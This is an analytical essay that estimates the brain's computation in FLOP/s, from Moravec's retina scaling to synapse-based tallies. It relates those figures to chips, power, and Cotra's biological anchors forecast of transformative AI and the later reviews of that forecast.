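A convincing test would use a task people already pay for, such as running a language model with 8 billion parameters for one user at a time. The researchers would measure the energy the whole machine draws at the plug, including memory, converters and any controlling computer. They would compare it with the best conventional chip made with similar manufacturing technology. That chip would run whichever model used the least energy while giving equally good answers at the same speed, with 4-bit precision if that was enough. An independent group would repeat the test on several copies of the machine, and again some months later, to check for variation and drift.

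Using a tenth of the energy or less would give the neuromorphic machine a clear advantage, but a gain of two or three times could disappear with the next generation of digital chips. None of the results above comes close to meeting these conditions, although the work on Loihi 2 at least compares a running chip with a sensible alternative.

Even a hundredfold energy saving would not change the operation count. A conventional chip runs an 8-billion-parameter model with about 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token, and that many would still be enough to produce the same answers. The saving would make it more plausible that physics like the brain's can do a lot of arithmetic on 20 watts, but it would not justify assigning more operations to each synaptic event.

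The same applies to speed. An analogue circuit with smaller capacitors can go through the same sequence of voltages 1,000 times faster, as BrainScaleS-2 does. In a part of the review by Ulmann and colleagues, Olivier Bournez explains that running time is therefore a poor measure of how much an analogue machine computes. He recommends the length of the path that its voltages trace, which is the same at any speed. By that measure, digital computers can efficiently simulate analogue machines of the standard type, in line with the thesis of Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson.

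A neuromorphic machine would raise the count only if the best digital program needed far more operations to match it than an ordinary count of the machine's parts suggests. The optical computer is a useful check because Kalinin and colleagues compared it directly with its digital simulation, and the two chose the same label for 99.8 per cent of the test images. The simulation needed about nine passes through 256 weights, or roughly 2,300 multiplications per image, and didn't model the light's path through the lenses. Counting the machine's weights and passes gives the same figure.

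## What follows for estimates of machine equivalence

A computer could be equivalent to a brain in at least three senses, and each takes a different amount of computation.

A computer is equivalent to the brain in the least demanding sense if it performs the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, by any method. Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for this. In a stricter sense, the computer also has to work the way the brain works, down to some level of detail, such as the firing of single neurons. The third sense concerns what engineers could build in practice. Nobody knows how to write by hand a program with all of a person's abilities, so engineers would have to find one by training, and they would need enough computation for the whole search. For example, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself in training. The requirement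 is a speed in FLOP/s for the first two senses and a total in FLOP for the third.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated that 1,000 computer instructions per second for each neuron would match human behaviour. He added that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed spikes per second. His estimate can still hold because he had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

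### Past estimates

Besides Moravec's, the best-known estimates come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom. They use different units and methods:

| Estimate | Per second | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | Computer instructions | Scale up a program that imitates the retina |
| Bostrom | 10^17 | Operations | Multiply synapses, firing rate and bits per signal |
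| Kurzweil | Up to 10^19 | Calculations | Simulate neurons in detail |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 to 10^43 | FLOP | Simulate the brain at levels from groups of neurons down to single molecules |

Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 5 bits per signal and an average firing rate of 100 Hz. The standard count uses 0.1 to 1 Hz, which would lower his estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Kurzweil's highest figure and most of those in the 2008 survey are for simulating biological detail, so they concern the stricter sense of equivalence. Kurzweil thought about 10^16 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities.

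The estimates for performing the brain's tasks are therefore much closer together than the table suggests. With Bostrom's firing rate corrected, they range from about 10^14 to 10^16. This agreement is only mild support for them, since several use the same counts of neurons and synapses.

### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Moravec's estimate is an exception because it starts from a program that can already do the job of one part of the brain, rather than from synapses. It then scales up from that program to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method.

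The retina has about 100 million neurons and sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre reports differences in brightness, over space or time, in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs of the 1990s took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

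Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second.

The estimate depends on how you measure the brain's size relative to the retina's. Moravec compared volumes. By his figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate by neuron count that came to 10^13. Volume is probably the better guide, because it includes wiring, and a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. But nobody has shown that computation is proportional to volume, and the choice of measure can change the result by a factor of 100.

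The program also does only what its designers believed the retina does. If the retina does more than detect edges and movement, 10^9 is too low. Some estimates based on recent deep network models of retinal neurons are higher, but Carlsmith treats them as very weak evidence.

A similar comparison is possible for the visual cortex. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, or 10^11 FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. If it does the work of 1 per cent of the brain, the whole brain would need 10^13 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also handles depth, movement and attention, and if naming objects were only 1 per cent of what it does, the estimate would rise to 10^15 FLOP/s. Both percentages are guesses, and the estimates are no more reliable than those guesses. Carlsmith takes estimates of this kind as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s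 isn't much too low.

### A combined estimate

An estimate that starts from synapses can include the main things that critics say a simple count misses. The table begins with 10^14 synaptic events per second, the middle of the standard range, and 10^11 neurons:

| Step | FLOP/s added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One addition per synaptic event | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Filtering, shared among each neuron's synapses | 6 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^14 |
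| Firing decisions, with Izhikevich's model and 1-millisecond steps | 1.3 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Learning, at 10 FLOP per synaptic event | 10^15 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Dendrites, with the Branch-ELM for every cortical neuron | 9 × 10^16 | About 10^17 |

If each synapse needs its own filter, Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP per event replaces the figure for a shared filter. Filtering then adds 4 × 10^15, bringing the total before dendrites to about 6 × 10^15. Accepting the strongest argument that analogue processing raises the count therefore increases this estimate by a factor of about two.

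For cortical neurons, the last step replaces most of the earlier ones. The Branch-ELM already adds up inputs, filters them over time and predicts spikes, so a program that uses it doesn't also need Izhikevich's equations for the same cells. Adding the rows together therefore counts some operations twice, but this barely changes the total because the last row is much larger than the others.

Multiplying them would do a great deal of harm. You might reason that filtering multiplies the work by 40, millisecond time steps by 1,000, and a hundred dendritic branches by 100:

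10^14 × 40 × 1,000 × 100 = 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s

This is 4,000 times too high, even if dendrites matter a lot, because the three factors overlap. The 40 FLOP for filtering covers following one response through 20 milliseconds, so it already includes the time steps. The factor of 1,000 applies to a program that updates every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, so it should multiply the number of synapses, not the number of events. The factor of 100 for branches assumes that the program updates each branch every millisecond, so it also includes the time steps.

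Some factors are independent and can correctly be multiplied. Ten times as many synaptic events would require ten times as much synaptic computation. If human cortical neurons took ten times as much arithmetic as the rat neuron behind the Branch-ELM, the total would rise to about 10^18. If they also needed steps of a tenth of a millisecond, it would rise to 10^19. There is some evidence that human neurons are more complex, but little for the tenfold figure, and none that the cortex as a whole needs the shorter steps.

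Complicated learning would add at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s if a program had to update every synapse each millisecond. The table has no rows for oscillations, waves and multiplexing because the other rows already include the events involved.

For performing the brain's tasks, 3 × 10^15 seems a reasonable central figure and 10^17 a reasonable cautious one. The real requirement could be well below both, because a program might not need to imitate neurons.

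### From operations to chips and power

At 8-bit precision, Nvidia's B200 does up to 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on about 1,000 watts. If 8 bits are enough and a program could keep the chip fully busy, the estimates would convert like this:

| Operations per second | Chips needed for the arithmetic | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.02 | 22 watts |
| 3 × 10^15 | 0.7 | 670 watts |
| 10^17 | 22 | 22 kilowatts |
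| 10^18 | 220 | 220 kilowatts |
| 2 × 10^21 (seven-layer network for each neuron) | 440,000 | 440 megawatts |

If an analogue chip did the same operations with a hundredth of the energy, a machine doing 10^17 of them per second would use 220 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about 2 cents an hour, down from $2.20. Running the same program on B200s would still take 22 of them, so the estimate of 10^17 would not change, although a machine that fast might become affordable sooner.

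Memory could easily require more hardware than arithmetic. At 3 × 10^15 operations per second, one B200 could do the arithmetic, but storing as much as the brain's synapses hold would take hundreds of chips. Carlsmith mentions that Izhikevich ran into this problem with a large brain simulation. Storing the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so Izhikevich's program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step instead.

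Moravec thought memory and speed requirements would stay in balance. Computers had long come with about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and he gave the brain the same ratio, with one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. A chip with the B200's speed and 288 gigabytes of memory has one byte for about every 16,000 operations per second. So a FLOP/s figure is now a worse guide to the size of a brain-like machine than it was in 1998. It is less clear how much memory a machine would need just to perform the brain's tasks, since it might store knowledge more compactly than synapses do.

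### Comparison with running AI systems

AI systems that already do some of the brain's tasks provide a test that doesn't depend on neuroscience. Take a language model that uses 49 billion parameters for each token, with a multiplication and an addition for each parameter:

2 × 49 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 × 100 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s

The rate of 100 tokens per second is an assumption, and attention adds some operations when the text is long. At the speed of ordinary conversation, about 150 words or 200 tokens per minute, the model would need only about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

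If this model translates a contract as well as a good translator, 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for translating contracts. No discovery about dendrites, or anything else in the translator's brain, could change that. But the comparison doesn't show that the translator's brain does only 10^13 operations per second, or that 10^13 FLOP/s would be enough to cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The comparison also has to include all the computation that went into the answer. A model running at 10^13 FLOP/s that writes 100,000 tokens of working before it replies uses 10^16 FLOP over nearly 17 minutes. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do the same amount of computation in ten seconds. If the developers run a thousand copies of the model at once and keep the best answer, the speed they need rises to 10^16 FLOP/s.

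A growing number of tasks pass this test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described this length as being in the range of hours and approaching a day. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. People may well still do better on projects that take weeks, but METR's tasks are too short to measure the gap.

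People also seem to learn from less data than AI models do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, discusses which limitations of current AI might last. One contributor finds two especially plausible, difficulty learning continually during use and difficulty learning from little data. By one estimate, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. According to the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI is not yet so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

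A machine may be fast enough for one of these tasks and still fail because it has the wrong training, too little memory or no way to gather the information it needs. In the 1980s, Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time, by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020, the V100 could run ten times that many operations per second for about the same price. It couldn't do everything a person can, but this doesn't refute his estimate, because nobody had the right software to run on it.

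A better test would be to give the same program more computation, by running it a hundred times longer or running a hundred times as many copies. If it then succeeds, a shortage of operations was at least part of the problem. If it still fails, the cause is probably something else.

### What training adds

In data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the first model estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The 10^13 FLOP/s machine in the example above would need more than 300,000 years to do that much computation. Training at this scale is feasible because companies can split the work across tens of thousands of chips and run them for months.

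Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used his brain estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As she explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she used the date when developers could afford this training as a stand-in for the date when transformative AI would arrive.

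She started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10^16 for the model, because engineers' designs might be less efficient than evolution's. Existing networks suggested that a model running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. Training would then take:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. The exponent α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. H is the effective horizon, the length of experience in one example. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has improved its performance. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at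 once, but learning to run a company might take years of experience per example.

The typical requirement rose from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to about 10^38 for long ones. Even the lower figure is equivalent to about 30 million years (10^15 seconds) of experience at 10^16 FLOP/s.

Cotra wasn't sure that this was the right comparison, so she combined it with three others:

| Comparison | Typical training FLOP | Weight |
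|---|---|---|
| Learning in one human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Parameters as numerous as the bytes in the human genome | About 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Between the short and long horizons | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| All animal brains throughout evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that even the evolutionary figure was too low. For the lifetime figure, she multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) to get 10^24 FLOP, then multiplied that by 1,000, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. The genome figure here is a rough calculation from her inputs of 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one example per parameter, and five years of experience per example.

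She also ruled out totals below about 10^23 FLOP. Developers had already reached that level, and she reasoned that if less were enough, some company would have built a transformative model. Bad software could also explain why none had, but her inference is fair because she was estimating how much computation 2020's methods would need, however inefficient they were.

### How far an error moves the date

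If the training compute that developers can afford grows fivefold each year, an error in the requirement moves the forecast by:

years = log(size of error) ÷ log 5

A tenfold error therefore moves the date by about 1.4 years, and a 1,000-fold error moves it by about 4.3 years, so people can disagree widely about the brain and still expect similar dates.

An error in the brain estimate can cause a larger error in the training requirement. In Cotra's neural network formula, a model that uses more FLOP/s also has more parameters, so it needs more training examples. Ten times the FLOP/s therefore requires 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63 times, the training compute. In the lifetime and genome comparisons, training compute rises only in proportion to the brain estimate. The evolutionary comparison uses about 10,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^21 tiny worms, so a mistake about human dendrites wouldn't affect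 it.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay if it enters once | Delay in the neural network formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 5.2 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 years | 15 years |

Dendrites might raise the requirement from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which would push the forecast date back by about three to five years. The seven-layer network would push it back by about nine to sixteen years.

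These delays assume that growth continues. *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of a later forecasting model, estimates that training compute grows four to five times a year but forecasts that spending will limit this growth from around 2030. If growth then came only from falling hardware prices, with the same money buying 1.5 times as much compute each year, a factor of ten would take nearly six years and a factor of 1,000 about seventeen. The accuracy of the brain estimate therefore matters much more if compute grows slowly.

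### How the 2020 forecast fared

Cotra's typical date for transformative AI was around 2050. Most recent forecasts are much earlier, and reviewers disagree about what went wrong.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the error in Cotra's forecast to one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but Epoch's later estimate is about 200 per cent, which means that efficiency triples each year. Together with increased spending and better hardware, this made effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grow 10.7 times a year, while the forecast implied 3.6. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, for which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, and she had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the forecast she had researched least.

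An error in a growth rate compounds, unlike an error in the brain estimate. Quantities growing 3-fold and 1.3-fold a year differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year and by a factor of more than 1,000 after about eight. By then, the error matters as much as a thousandfold error in the estimate of the training compute required.

A rough calculation supports this diagnosis. By 2025, five years of threefold annual progress would have made 10^26 FLOP equivalent to about 2.4 × 10^28 in 2020 terms. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the short-horizon requirement of 10^31 in late 2027 and the midpoint between the short and long horizons, about 3 × 10^34, around the start of 2031. Astral Codex Ten reports that putting Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gives a similar date of 2030.

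*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees and attributes the failure to the compute requirement itself. Averaging estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but the critique argues that the process that generated these estimates was disconnected from reality, and that the inclusion of 10^21 worms should have been a warning. Astral Codex Ten replies in effect that the extreme comparisons cancel out, since keeping only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This answers the complaint about worms, but the forecast still depends on the brain estimate and the assumptions about training.

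The critic also points out that newer models use extra computation while they work on an answer. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. If developers can replace some training with more computation per answer, a forecast based on training compute alone will give too late a date. This criticism seems fair, though nobody knows how much training developers can replace this way.

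*Takeoff speeds update* offers some evidence on both sides. Replacing Davidson's growth rates with Epoch's moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The model's author then also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32, which moved the date to late 2028. This second change rests on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. It suggests that the original requirement may have been several thousand times too high, but it can't establish that.

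Other inputs to the model were also uncertain. In a forecasting tournament described in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) differed substantially from Cotra on hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Using their numbers changed the model's output a lot, even with her compute requirement unchanged.

None of these reviews can settle the matter yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. A corrected model that gives 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but that doesn't show it is right. Current AI models do raise doubts about her figure of 10^16 FLOP/s for running speed. If systems at around 10^13 FLOP/s become transformative without growing much, her figure was too high by a factor of up to 1,000.

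*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record overall. Around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s, which looks far more plausible now than it did to most people then. But the paper's own forecast no longer uses the brain to set the compute requirement. It extrapolates METR's measurements of task length instead, on the grounds that the performance of existing AI systems is now better evidence. An error in the brain's operation count doesn't change the date in a forecast like that.
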